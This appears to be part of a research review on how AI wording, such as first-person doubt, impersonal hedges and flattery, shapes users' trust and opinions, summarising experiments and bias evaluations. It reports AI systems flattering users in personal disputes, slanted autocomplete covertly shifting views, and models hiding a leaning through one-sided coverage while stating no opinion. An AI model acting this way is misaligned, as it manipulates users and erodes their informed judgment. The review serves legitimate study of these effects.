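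Both of those tests compare doubt with no doubt. Testing whether the pronoun matters requires comparing the two kinds of doubt with each other, 74.8% against 77.6% agreement. Kim and colleagues did this and found no significant difference in agreement, accuracy or confidence in the AI's answers. The 2.8-point gap in agreement has a margin of error of about 4 points, by a rough calculation from the sample sizes, so changing "I'm not sure" to "It's not clear" might have no effect on agreement or might raise it by several points.

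The pronoun did significantly affect willingness to use the system. First-person doubt lowered it to 2.91, below both the impersonal version and the version with no doubt. One participant in the first-person group complained that the system was "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. A company therefore has a commercial reason to prefer "It's not clear", whether or not that wording protects users from wrong answers.

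Even this difference may be partly due to the word "guess" rather than the pronoun. Some of the first-person answers said "I'd guess", while all the impersonal ones said "it seems like". In Oba and Berger's experiment with article recommendations, "I guess" did far worse than "I believe".

### Doubt about the system and doubt about the question

Each participant in the two doubt groups saw four answers with doubt and four without. Comparing these within each group gives almost the opposite impression:

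| Agreement with the AI | Answers without doubt | Answers with doubt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 79.5% | 73.4% | 6.1 points |
| Impersonal group | 84.7% | 70.9% | 13.8 points |

In this table, the drop was significant for impersonal doubt but not for first-person doubt. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that "It's not clear" was the stronger warning, which would be the same mistake in reverse.

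A difference in what the two phrases describe could explain the results in both tables. "I'm not sure" describes the system, so it may make readers warier of everything the system writes, including answers stated without doubt, while "It's not clear" describes the question and may make them careful about that question only. Agreement with the answers stated without doubt was lower in the first-person group (79.5% against 84.7%), although a gap of that size could be chance.

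Participants' explanations are consistent with this. When asked why the system had expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group). Changing the pronoun may therefore change what people think the system's doubt is about, even if it makes little difference to how much they themselves doubt.

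The two wordings had nearly the same effect on the sources participants said they used. When the AI expressed doubt, the share who said they had based their own answer on the AI's fell by 16 percentage points in the first-person group and 17 in the impersonal group. More people in both groups said they had searched the web, though the increase was significant only for first-person doubt.

A user who asks a chatbot about two job offers may see only one doubtful answer. The figures after a single doubtful answer are probably more relevant to that user, and they differ little. Agreement was 73.4% after first-person doubt and 70.9% after impersonal doubt. The pronoun might matter more to someone who uses the same chatbot every day and forms a view of how reliable it is.

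### What happened when the AI was wrong

Less agreement with the AI is an improvement only if people agree less with its wrong answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so when the AI was wrong, anyone who also answered incorrectly had given the same answer as the AI.

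| | No AI | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 35.3% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |

People without AI gave the wrong answer 35.3% of the time. The rate was about 32 percentage points higher among people whose AI stated the wrong answer without expressing doubt. It was about 17 points higher in the group whose AI expressed doubt in the first person, and about 25 points higher in the group whose AI expressed it impersonally. First-person doubt roughly halved the influence of the wrong answers, although it appeared on only half of them, and impersonal doubt reduced that influence by less than a quarter. Neither kind made people noticeably worse at accepting right answers overall.

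The results for individual answers are less favourable to the first person. When the AI was wrong, impersonal doubt about that answer raised accuracy by about 15 points, compared with about 8 for first-person doubt. But it also led people to reject more correct answers, which lowered their accuracy on those by about 12 points, compared with three or four for first-person doubt. Dividing the data this finely leaves few answers in each category, so these figures are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing a wording.

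Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation that may reconcile the experiment with Oba and Berger's finding that personal hedges persuade more than general ones. They suggest that the first person involves readers more and so strengthens whatever message comes with it. If so, a ban on the first person would weaken both "It seems to me that this grill is great", which is mainly a recommendation, and "I'm not sure, but", which is mainly a warning. They also advise caution about first-person expressions of confidence, which might increase overreliance, but did not test any.

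A filter could also delete the doubt instead of rewording it, for example by turning "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that the answer is yes" into "Yes". The evidence against deleting doubt is stronger than the evidence against rewording it. Participants' accuracy was 72.8% when the AI expressed doubt in the first person and 63.9% when it expressed none, a significant difference. How much accuracy a real chatbot's users would lose depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and few people would keep using one that was wrong half the time.

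The medical questions all had correct answers, so none of the AI's statements was a judgment. People who doubted a chatbot's view that the Leeds job is better would have no correct answer to look up. They might rely on their own priorities, or they might go along with the chatbot because nothing contradicts it.

### "Here's what I found"

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested a use of "I" that expresses neither doubt nor opinion. They had 2,165 American adults click a button to send 20 scripted questions to a simulated chatbot. Every answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest, but the answers were otherwise identical. About half of each group also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers.

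Participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky an error in it would be, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated how trustworthy and how humanlike the system seemed. Using "I" instead of "the system" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, but hearing the voice made the system seem slightly more humanlike and its answers more accurate. The voice raised the humanlikeness score by less than one point out of 25, so the experiment was large enough to detect small differences.

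The pronoun did matter for two of the five topics:

| Topic | With "I", answers seemed |
|---|---|
| Medication | More accurate and less risky |
| Careers | Less accurate and riskier |
| General health, travel and cooking | About the same |

Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication, where its answers were detailed, but made career information seem subjective. If they are right about career information, removing "I" could make some readers less cautious.

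However, four career questions are limited evidence for that conclusion. If the expert explanation were right, "I" should also have helped on the general health questions, but it made no difference there. It is not obvious, either, why pay ranges and the length of a computer science degree would seem subjective because the system says it "found" them.

The answers contained few judgments, even where the questions asked for advice. Someone who asked whether to visit the world's tallest volcano on holiday learned its height and that climbing it requires fitness. Someone who asked whether an educational administrator would earn enough learned that pay varies widely, which might mean good chances of advancement. One answer told people to eat a balanced diet and exercise to reduce their risk of diabetes, but hardly anyone would dispute that advice.

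This experiment is therefore good evidence about sentences like "Here is what I found about the two employers". Changing the pronoun in such a sentence seems to have little effect on readers' trust on average. Participants may also have stopped reading an opening they saw 20 times in a row, as Cohn and colleagues point out. A reader is less likely to skip "I think" in the middle of a recommendation.

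The phrase "the system found" did not lower trust in the system overall, which is also some reassurance for anyone considering wording such as "ChatGPT's answer favours Leeds". But "the system" is a blander label than a product name, so the result may not carry over.

Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", because the word increased trust in the medication answers. For anyone worried about overreliance, the career results would support keeping "I". The experiment recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether people would have acted on the answers.

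A chatbot's overall style may matter more than one pronoun. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues (2021), in *Chatbots language design*, showed people pairs of tourism chatbot answers that gave similar information but were worded differently, and asked which seemed more appropriate and more credible. The linguistic features of the answers predicted people's choices better than differences between the participants did. A system prompt that bans "I" could change many of those features together.

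### "I think" and "ShapeBot thinks"

Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, came closer to studying the wording of an opinion. Their participants guessed which category a shape belonged to, saw the guess of an AI assistant called ShapeBot, made a final decision, and then learned whether they had been right. Comparing participants' first guesses with their final decisions can show directly whether ShapeBot's guess changed their minds.

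In a second experiment, the researchers added explanations to ShapeBot's guesses and varied their wording. Kim and colleagues describe two of the differences: whether the explanation said "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks", and whether it said "thinks" or "knows". Both affected how much participants relied on ShapeBot. Overall, people agreed with it more when its language was "embracing" than when it was "distancing".

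This is the best evidence that changing the grammatical person in an AI's own guess can affect people's decisions. It also suggests that naming the system is not always neutral, although Cohn and colleagues found no overall difference between "I" and "the system". Two differences between the experiments could explain the differing results. ShapeBot's "I think" introduces a conclusion that might be wrong, while the simulated chatbot's "I found" introduces a search result. ShapeBot's users also had to decide at once whether to accept the guess, whereas the simulated chatbot's users only rated its answers.

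But the overall result for embracing and distancing language doesn't separate the effect of the pronoun from the effect of the verb's strength. A shape's category is also a matter of fact, and ShapeBot's users soon found out whether it had been right, which is feedback that teaches people when to trust an adviser. Someone choosing between a job in Leeds and one in Bristol doesn't get that feedback, because they never find out how the job they turned down would have gone.

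In an experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark, 24 participants asked a live chatbot trivia questions. The chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system" and sounded either sure or unsure. Participants rated its competence at 3.40 out of 5 when it sounded sure, whether it said "I" or "the system", and at 2.75 when it said "I" and sounded unsure.

When the chatbot sounded unsure, participants rated its integrity higher if it said "I" (3.52) than if it said "the system" (3.03). Some said in interviews that admitting doubt seemed honest. Participants were also more likely to prefer Google as their main source when the chatbot said "I" and sounded unsure than when it said "the system" and sounded sure. That comparison changes both the pronoun and the level of certainty, so it can't show which one affected their preference.

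In the interviews, many participants said they hadn't noticed the switch between "I" and "the system", while nearly everyone had reacted to the change in certainty. Every participant had used all four versions, which should make a change of wording easier to spot than it is in ordinary use. Among those who noticed the switch, some trusted the chatbot more when it spoke like a person and others trusted it less. With so few people, the averages could easily hide such differences.

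### Whether "I" makes an AI seem human

These experiments give little support to Munger and Shneiderman's objection that "I" suggests a person. In the medical experiment, ratings of how humanlike the system seemed averaged 3.00 with first-person doubt, 3.13 with impersonal doubt and 3.07 with none, and the differences were not significant. With a much larger sample, Cohn and colleagues found that "I" changed neither how humanlike people rated the system nor how much they trusted it, although people who saw it as more humanlike trusted it more.

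These were single sessions with systems that answered preset questions. People who talk to a chatbot every evening about their problems might respond to "I" in ways that a 20-minute survey can't detect. Kim and colleagues also mention earlier research suggesting that people treat machines socially without being aware of it. If so, asking people how human a system seems would miss some of the effect.

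Developers and critics have often assumed, without testing it, that removing humanlike wording makes a system seem less human. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 11 papers that proposed changes to outputs for this purpose, and only five had tested whether the changes worked. In their own study, some participants considered a text humanlike because it implied a value judgment, even if it didn't state one. One wrote that "value judgments are indicative of human consciousness". To a reader like that, "The Leeds job is better" would still sound human after a filter had removed "I think".

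*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared descriptions of language models and recommendation systems with and without humanlike wording. It reports no meaningful effect on how participants saw the systems, although most of the comparisons for language models were inconclusive. Humanlike wording in an AI's own answers could have a different effect, because users deal with those answers directly.

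### Newer models and the missing experiment

The two large experiments from 2024 used older AI answers and interfaces. Kim and colleagues collected AI answers in July 2023 and participants' responses that September, when AI search was new to most people. Cohn and colleagues used short scripted replies and cited Google's Bard as a current chatbot. People have since had years to get used to chatbots that say "I", which may have made the pronoun less noticeable. They may also have learned to ignore "I'm not sure", or to take it more seriously.

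Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of either experiment with a current model, though one may exist. The closest recent work on banning the first person, *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026), examines only the model's behavior. It presents a system prompt with seven rules for AI programming tools. One rule bans the first person, and others ban greetings and expressions of feeling.

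Two of the prompt's rules go further than a ban on "I" and target the judgment as well as the wording. One forbids impersonal hedges such as "it seems like" and requires "unverified" or "unknown" instead. The other forbids impersonal preferences such as "It would be better to" and requires the model to state the trade-off, as in "X is faster but less readable". Applied to the job offers, these rules would produce something like the comparison of pay, commute and holidays, with no verdict.

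Miller tested the prompt in 780 short conversations with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, half with the rules and half without:

| Expressions found | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 735 | 1 |
| Impersonal hedges | 116 | 23 |
| Impersonal preferences | 3 | 1 |
| All seven kinds | 1,233 | 33 |

The model can evidently stop saying "I" almost completely when told to. But the search found only three impersonal preferences even without the rules, too few to show much about whether the prompt removes verdicts. The search also relied on fixed lists of phrases, which can't distinguish "the documentation recommends" from a recommendation by the model. Replies became about half as long, and Miller did not check whether useful caveats had disappeared with the small talk.

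Miller expects the plainer style to make people check the output more, arguing that "I've fixed the bug" implies somebody has verified the fix, while "Applied patch to line 42" prompts the user to verify it. Miller did not test this with users and calls a study of their behaviour the most pressing open question. The medical experiment gives some reason to doubt Miller's expectation, since participants followed wrong answers 67% of the time when those answers opened with a flat "Yes" or "No".

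*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI's tone was, which is close to varying judgment language, and whether the AI tailored its replies to each person. The 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that an expert had recommended, then talked to the AI and could change their decision. Most of those who had approved the budget rejected it afterwards, whichever version of the AI they talked to. Approving a budget involves weighing priorities, so it is closer to a judgment than a question of medical fact is. The result suggests that a conversation can change many people's decisions without the AI's tone making a detectable difference. However, every version of the AI could say "I", so the experiment did not test the effect of banning it.

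*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) had people discuss a topic with an AI that was either for or against it and either extroverted or introverted. It did not vary whether the AI presented the opinion as its own. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2026) varied how detailed and how confident AI answers were in an experiment with 304 people. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Radensky and colleagues varied how a music recommender expressed confidence. A song recommendation is a judgment of taste, but this experiment also did not vary whether the AI presented the judgment as its own.

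The searches found no experiment that gives people the same AI verdict with and without "I think" and measures both what they choose and whether they notice a judgment. Kim and colleagues' design could be adapted to do this by replacing the medical questions with choices such as the two job offers and asking participants afterwards whether the answer contained an opinion. The new version couldn't measure accuracy, because neither job is the correct answer, but it could still measure whether the verdict influenced people and whether they recognized it as a judgment.

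## Experiments on influence from AI text that states no opinion of its own

Several experiments have measured how much people's views change when an AI slants its text without presenting a view as its own, or gives a verdict without saying "I think". Some also asked participants whether the AI had seemed balanced, which is a rough measure of whether they noticed the slant.

### Suggestions inside the user's own sentence

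Writing assistants that suggest the next few words are an extreme case, because the user appears to be the one speaking. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others were in two groups that used an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in favor of social media in one group and against it in the other. Participants could accept the suggested words one at a time, ignore them or ask for new ones.

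People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

Laziness explains only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes writing, plenty of time for five sentences, still wrote posts that leaned toward the assistant's side.

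Few participants objected to the slant. When asked whether the suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced", 10% of participants whose own view matched the assistant's said no, compared with 30% of those whose view didn't. Disagreeing with an opinion seems to make it easier to spot. But the question may miss some people who noticed the slant, since someone could notice that every suggestion praised social media and still find that reasonable. Participants also reported their original view only after writing, when the assistant might already have changed it.

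Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, which is long obsolete, and deliberately gave its suggestions a strong slant. Their result shows that slanted suggestions can have an effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary ones.

### A newer version, with warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant typed "In my view," and the AI continued with "the death penalty should be illegal in America", followed by a constitutional argument. The AI supplied the verdict, but a filter that searched its output for first-person opinions would have deleted nothing, because the user had typed "In my view".

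*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. The suggestions moved people's views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and the list had a weaker effect.

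Readers of the list may have discounted the arguments because they could see that these were arguments. The difference could also come from the tasks, since one group read a list once while the other kept seeing the AI's points in the middle of writing a sentence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to find the cause. People might have inferred their opinions from what they had just written, adjusted their opinions to match it, or had the AI's points more readily in mind.

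The second experiment fixed a weakness in the 2023 design by recording people's opinions weeks beforehand. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions shifted their opinions toward the AI's side, while those who wrote alone did not.

In the first experiment, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words, which suggests that reading the suggestions was enough to influence them. This finding is less certain than the overall one because those people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the rest to begin with.

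Again, few participants recognized the influence. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

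The failed warnings are evidence against the idea that people will correct for a slant once they are told about it. They are weaker evidence about "I think", which appears beside the verdict it marks. Both warnings were separate from the suggestions, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside the biased text to work.

Interviews with people who write with AI suggest why they notice so little of its influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 AI-assisted writing sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then built on it. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

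These writers were in the same position as someone drafting an email to a friend about the job offers in Leeds and Bristol. The comparison doesn't extend to someone who asks a chatbot which job to take, because that user reads the answer as the chatbot's text and isn't finishing a sentence of their own. The experiments show that a judgment can influence people when nothing marks it as the AI's. They don't show that text with no judgment in it has influence, since the suggestions were full of opinions and arguments.

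### An "objective" chatbot

Chatbots that talk with the user are closer to the job example than those that talk for the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three proposals with a chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to be objective, two were told to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Participants rated their agreement with each proposal, and their confidence in that opinion, before and after the discussion.

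| Version | Discussions that changed the rating | Rating moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly flattering | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants changed their rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the chatbot versions. However, they gave the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respecting their viewpoint, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering version. They also found the objective version less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions.

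The label "objective" is misleading, because that version wasn't instructed to keep its opinions to itself or to avoid "I". Its instructions were to push back on mistakes, hold its position under pressure, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, and they even recommended the phrase "I am not certain, but". So the first column doesn't prove that a neutral style influences people as much as an opinionated one. The flattering versions were instructed to be warm, to agree and to avoid sounding doubtful. Because agreement, warmth, length and expressions of doubt all changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

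The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the versions had equal influence, because the first column counts a change in either direction. A chatbot that made 37 people in 100 more favourable to a four-day week would score the same as one that made 37 less favourable. The directions did differ. People who used the objective version moved 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the proposals, on a five-point scale, than people who used the version with no special instructions. Naveed and Fain point out that this isn't necessarily movement away from a person's own starting view.

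The groups were also small, with about 50 people per version and three discussions each. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is at least 11 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed one version changing people's ratings a quarter more often than another.

Nobody rated the proposals twice without talking to a chatbot in between. Some people change their rating the second time for no reason, so part of the 37% may have nothing to do with AI. The difference in direction between the versions is better evidence of influence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

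The experiment provides little evidence about whether people notice when a chatbot favours one side of the debate. They could find the chatbot disrespectful without noticing this, or notice it without minding. The low ratings do give developers a commercial reason to avoid open disagreement, much as the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues gave them a reason to avoid "I'm not sure".

### Flattery that people call objective

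Flattery can contain a judgment. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister and the chatbot replies "You are not in the wrong", it has judged the quarrel without saying "I think". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested replies of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. *Dehumanizing Machines* is a different paper whose first author is also called Cheng.

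In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the person describing it to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. People who read the flattering reply rated their behaviour about two points closer to "right" on a seven-point scale than people who read the critical one, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

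In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The gap was about one point this time, and the flattering chatbot again made people less willing to repair the relationship.

These effects are large for verdicts that can be given without "I think", but both groups received a verdict. In the live experiment, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap therefore combines any increase caused by the flattering chatbot with any decrease caused by the critical one. The two can't be separated because no group reflected on the conflict alone.

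The first experiment also varied the style of the replies. Half sounded machine-like and half sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The style made no significant difference to how right people thought they had been. This fits the small effects of "I" on trust that Cohn and colleagues found, although a friendly tone involves much more than a pronoun.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants to write down their impressions of the AI, then used a language model to count how many described it as objective, unbiased or neutral. Such descriptions appeared in 7% of the comments on flattering AI and 8% of those on critical AI, a difference that could easily be chance. One participant praised the AI's "helpful guidance free from bias".

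Participants volunteered these descriptions, so many more than 7% may have believed that the flattering AI was objective. The more useful finding is that participants called the AI objective about as often when it took their side as when it condemned them, even though the researchers had decided in advance which side it would take in both cases.

Some of the influence may also have come from what the AI left out. The flattering AI mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and was less likely to consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these omissions may have made people less willing to make amends, though they didn't test this. A rule about wording would not make the AI include the other person's side.

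### Hesitant, plain and confident answers

The experiment by Wu and colleagues shows most directly what happens when an AI's answer loses its expressions of doubt. Each of the 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 statements of opinion, the latter from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how far they believed or agreed with each one, read an AI response, and moved the slider again. The responses came in three tones, with the same underlying content:

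| Tone | Typical phrases | Movement toward the AI's side | Influence people thought it had (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | "I'm not sure", "It is not clear" | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Plain | None of either kind | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Confident | "I am confident", "Undoubtedly" | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

Plain answers, the kind left when a filter deletes both "I'm not sure" and "I am confident", shifted people's views the most. Both plain and confident answers shifted views significantly further than hesitant ones, but only plain answers made people significantly more likely to change sides. Wu and colleagues compared the plain and confident tones only with the hesitant one, so the 2.4-point lead of plain answers over confident ones is less certain. Adding facts, statistics and sources also increased the shift by an estimated 3.7 points.

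The hesitant answers mixed personal phrases with impersonal ones, so the experiment can't show whether the "I" in "I'm not sure" mattered. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of phrase, but only for medical facts. Wu and colleagues tested opinions as well as factual claims. People moved less on opinions, by an average of 10.9 points, than on factual claims, where the average was 15.4. The figures for tone combine opinions and factual claims, so the effect of hesitancy on opinions alone could be larger or smaller.

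After reading the AI's responses, participants agreed with it on 65.2% of the opinions. The experiment had no group without AI for comparison, but the AI took the participant's side on half of the opinions and the opposite side on the other half. If people had ignored it, or changed their minds at random, they would therefore have agreed with it about 50% of the time.

Nearly all participants knew that the AI had taken a side. After each response, they had to say which side, and they were wrong in only 9.8% of cases. They also had a rough idea of its effect on them, since they reported the least influence from hesitant answers, which did move them least. The people using slanted writing assistants mostly lacked this awareness. But answering that question after every response makes a judgment hard to miss, and ordinary users aren't asked it.

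Recognising a judgment therefore didn't stop people from moving toward it. They might have moved further if they hadn't recognised it, but testing that would require a second group who read the same responses without noticing a judgment in them.

### Telling people that the AI is biased

If "I think" protects readers, it is presumably because they discount claims they recognize as judgments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests a version of this idea in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief over three rounds with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

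Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with true facts about donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

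With no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error from 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice about bias had no significant effect.

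So people discounted what ChatGPT told them when they had a specific reason to distrust it, but it kept most of its influence. The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%, because the researchers chose people who agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have rated it lower the second time without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the drop in every group, the conversation itself lowered ratings by 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the longer warning, a reduction of 34%.

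In the transcripts, people who had seen the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT wrote. The warning seems to have led to discounting by prompting them to look for objections. Someone using a writing assistant has less opportunity to do that, which might be one reason the warnings in Williams-Ceci's experiment failed.

However, the experiment is a limited test of whether people recognize that an AI is arguing for a view, because ChatGPT openly argued against the participants' beliefs in all four groups. Even people who saw no warning almost certainly noticed that it disagreed with them. The partisan warnings made people more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, so they changed what people believed about the source of the argument rather than whether they noticed that it was arguing.

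Unlike either partisan warning, "I think" doesn't suggest that the speaker is on the other side. Much of the 28% may come from hostility toward the opposing party, and few people would feel similar hostility toward a chatbot that prefers Leeds. The general notice is closer to "I think" in strength, and it had no measurable effect. However, participants saw it only once, before the conversation began, while "I think" can accompany every verdict.

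The warnings that worked told people which way the AI leaned, as did the disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which named the position the chatbot would push. If that information is what allows people to resist, deleting "I think" from "I think the Leeds job is better" may do the reader little harm, because the sentence still shows which job the chatbot favours. The harm would be greater if a chatbot that can't state its preference expressed it through emphasis and omission instead, because the reader would no longer know which way to correct.

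## Tests for leanings in models that avoid stating opinions

A chatbot that no longer states which side it prefers may still give that side better arguments. Researchers can check for this without recruiting readers by collecting many of the model's answers and scoring them separately for stated opinions and one-sidedness. These tests can show whether a model has stopped favouring one side or has only stopped stating a preference, but they don't measure the answers' influence on readers.

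### OpenAI's five measures

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for political leanings. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization". The neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the charged conservative one includes the claim "Our country is being invaded".

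Another model then graded each answer for five kinds of bias and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Measure | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the political stance in the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own and not as other people's |
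| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a good reason |

The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models* gives an example of the scoring. A user asks why the United States spends money on "endless wars" instead of healthcare or education. An answer that openly agreed with the complaint scored 0.67, and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.00.

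The two GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested had bias scores about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3, and did better on all five measures. The older models' scores were already low, at worst 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate its standard of objectivity, also scored above zero, so part of each score may reflect the strictness of the grader. If a model's score fell from 0.10 to 0.07 and a fully acceptable answer scored 0.03, the avoidable part of the model's score would have fallen from 0.07 to 0.04, or by 43%.

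When OpenAI's models did show bias, they mostly stated personal opinions, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's stance. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to about 1% of those could show signs of bias and still be consistent with the estimate.

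### Why one score isn't enough

A single bias score can fall because a model has become more balanced or because it has stopped saying "I think". Separate measures can tell these apart. Here are invented scores for a model before and after training that discourages stated opinions:

| | Personal political expression | Asymmetric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After, if the leaning has gone | 0.05 | 0.05 |
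| After, if the model only hides it | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After, if it moves into the coverage | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Averaging the two columns would make the third row look like an improvement, from 0.20 to 0.125. OpenAI's reported results differ from that row because asymmetric coverage also improved. They are some of the better evidence that a model can state fewer opinions without simply hiding them. The size of each improvement still matters, because both measures would also improve if stated opinions fell a lot and asymmetric coverage fell only slightly.

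The boundary between personal expression and asymmetric coverage is also unclear. "The death penalty is wrong" states an opinion without attributing it to anyone, so a grader could count it as personal expression, asymmetric coverage or both. "Many people consider the death penalty wrong" might not count as personal expression at all, because it attributes the opinion to someone else. And because one grader scores all five measures together, an "I think" could lead it to check the rest of the answer more closely for one-sidedness. Deleting the phrase might then lower the asymmetric coverage score even though the coverage was the same.

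The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models under test, so it may miss a slant that it shares. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for concern, because the models it audited often labelled neutral news articles left-leaning. They identified "Far Left" content correctly 19.2% of the time and "Far Right" content only 2.0% of the time. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers, but the company also wrote those answers and the definition of bias behind them.

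OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources. This is a large omission because a model can favour one side of a political question by choosing whom to cite. The detailed results cover only American English. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides its willingness to give opinions, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of a ban on opinions.

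### Asking the same thing about both sides

The closest thing to a 2026 update is a paper from outside OpenAI, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other recent models for "covert political bias", meaning that a model treats the two sides differently without openly taking a position. They point out that even the order of two clauses can introduce this bias. "His speech was well received but contained controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same two facts in reverse order.

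The test gives a model the same request about two subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The model has to argue for and against each subject. GPT-5.5 then compares the paired answers, checking for 38 techniques such as adding caveats to only one of them.

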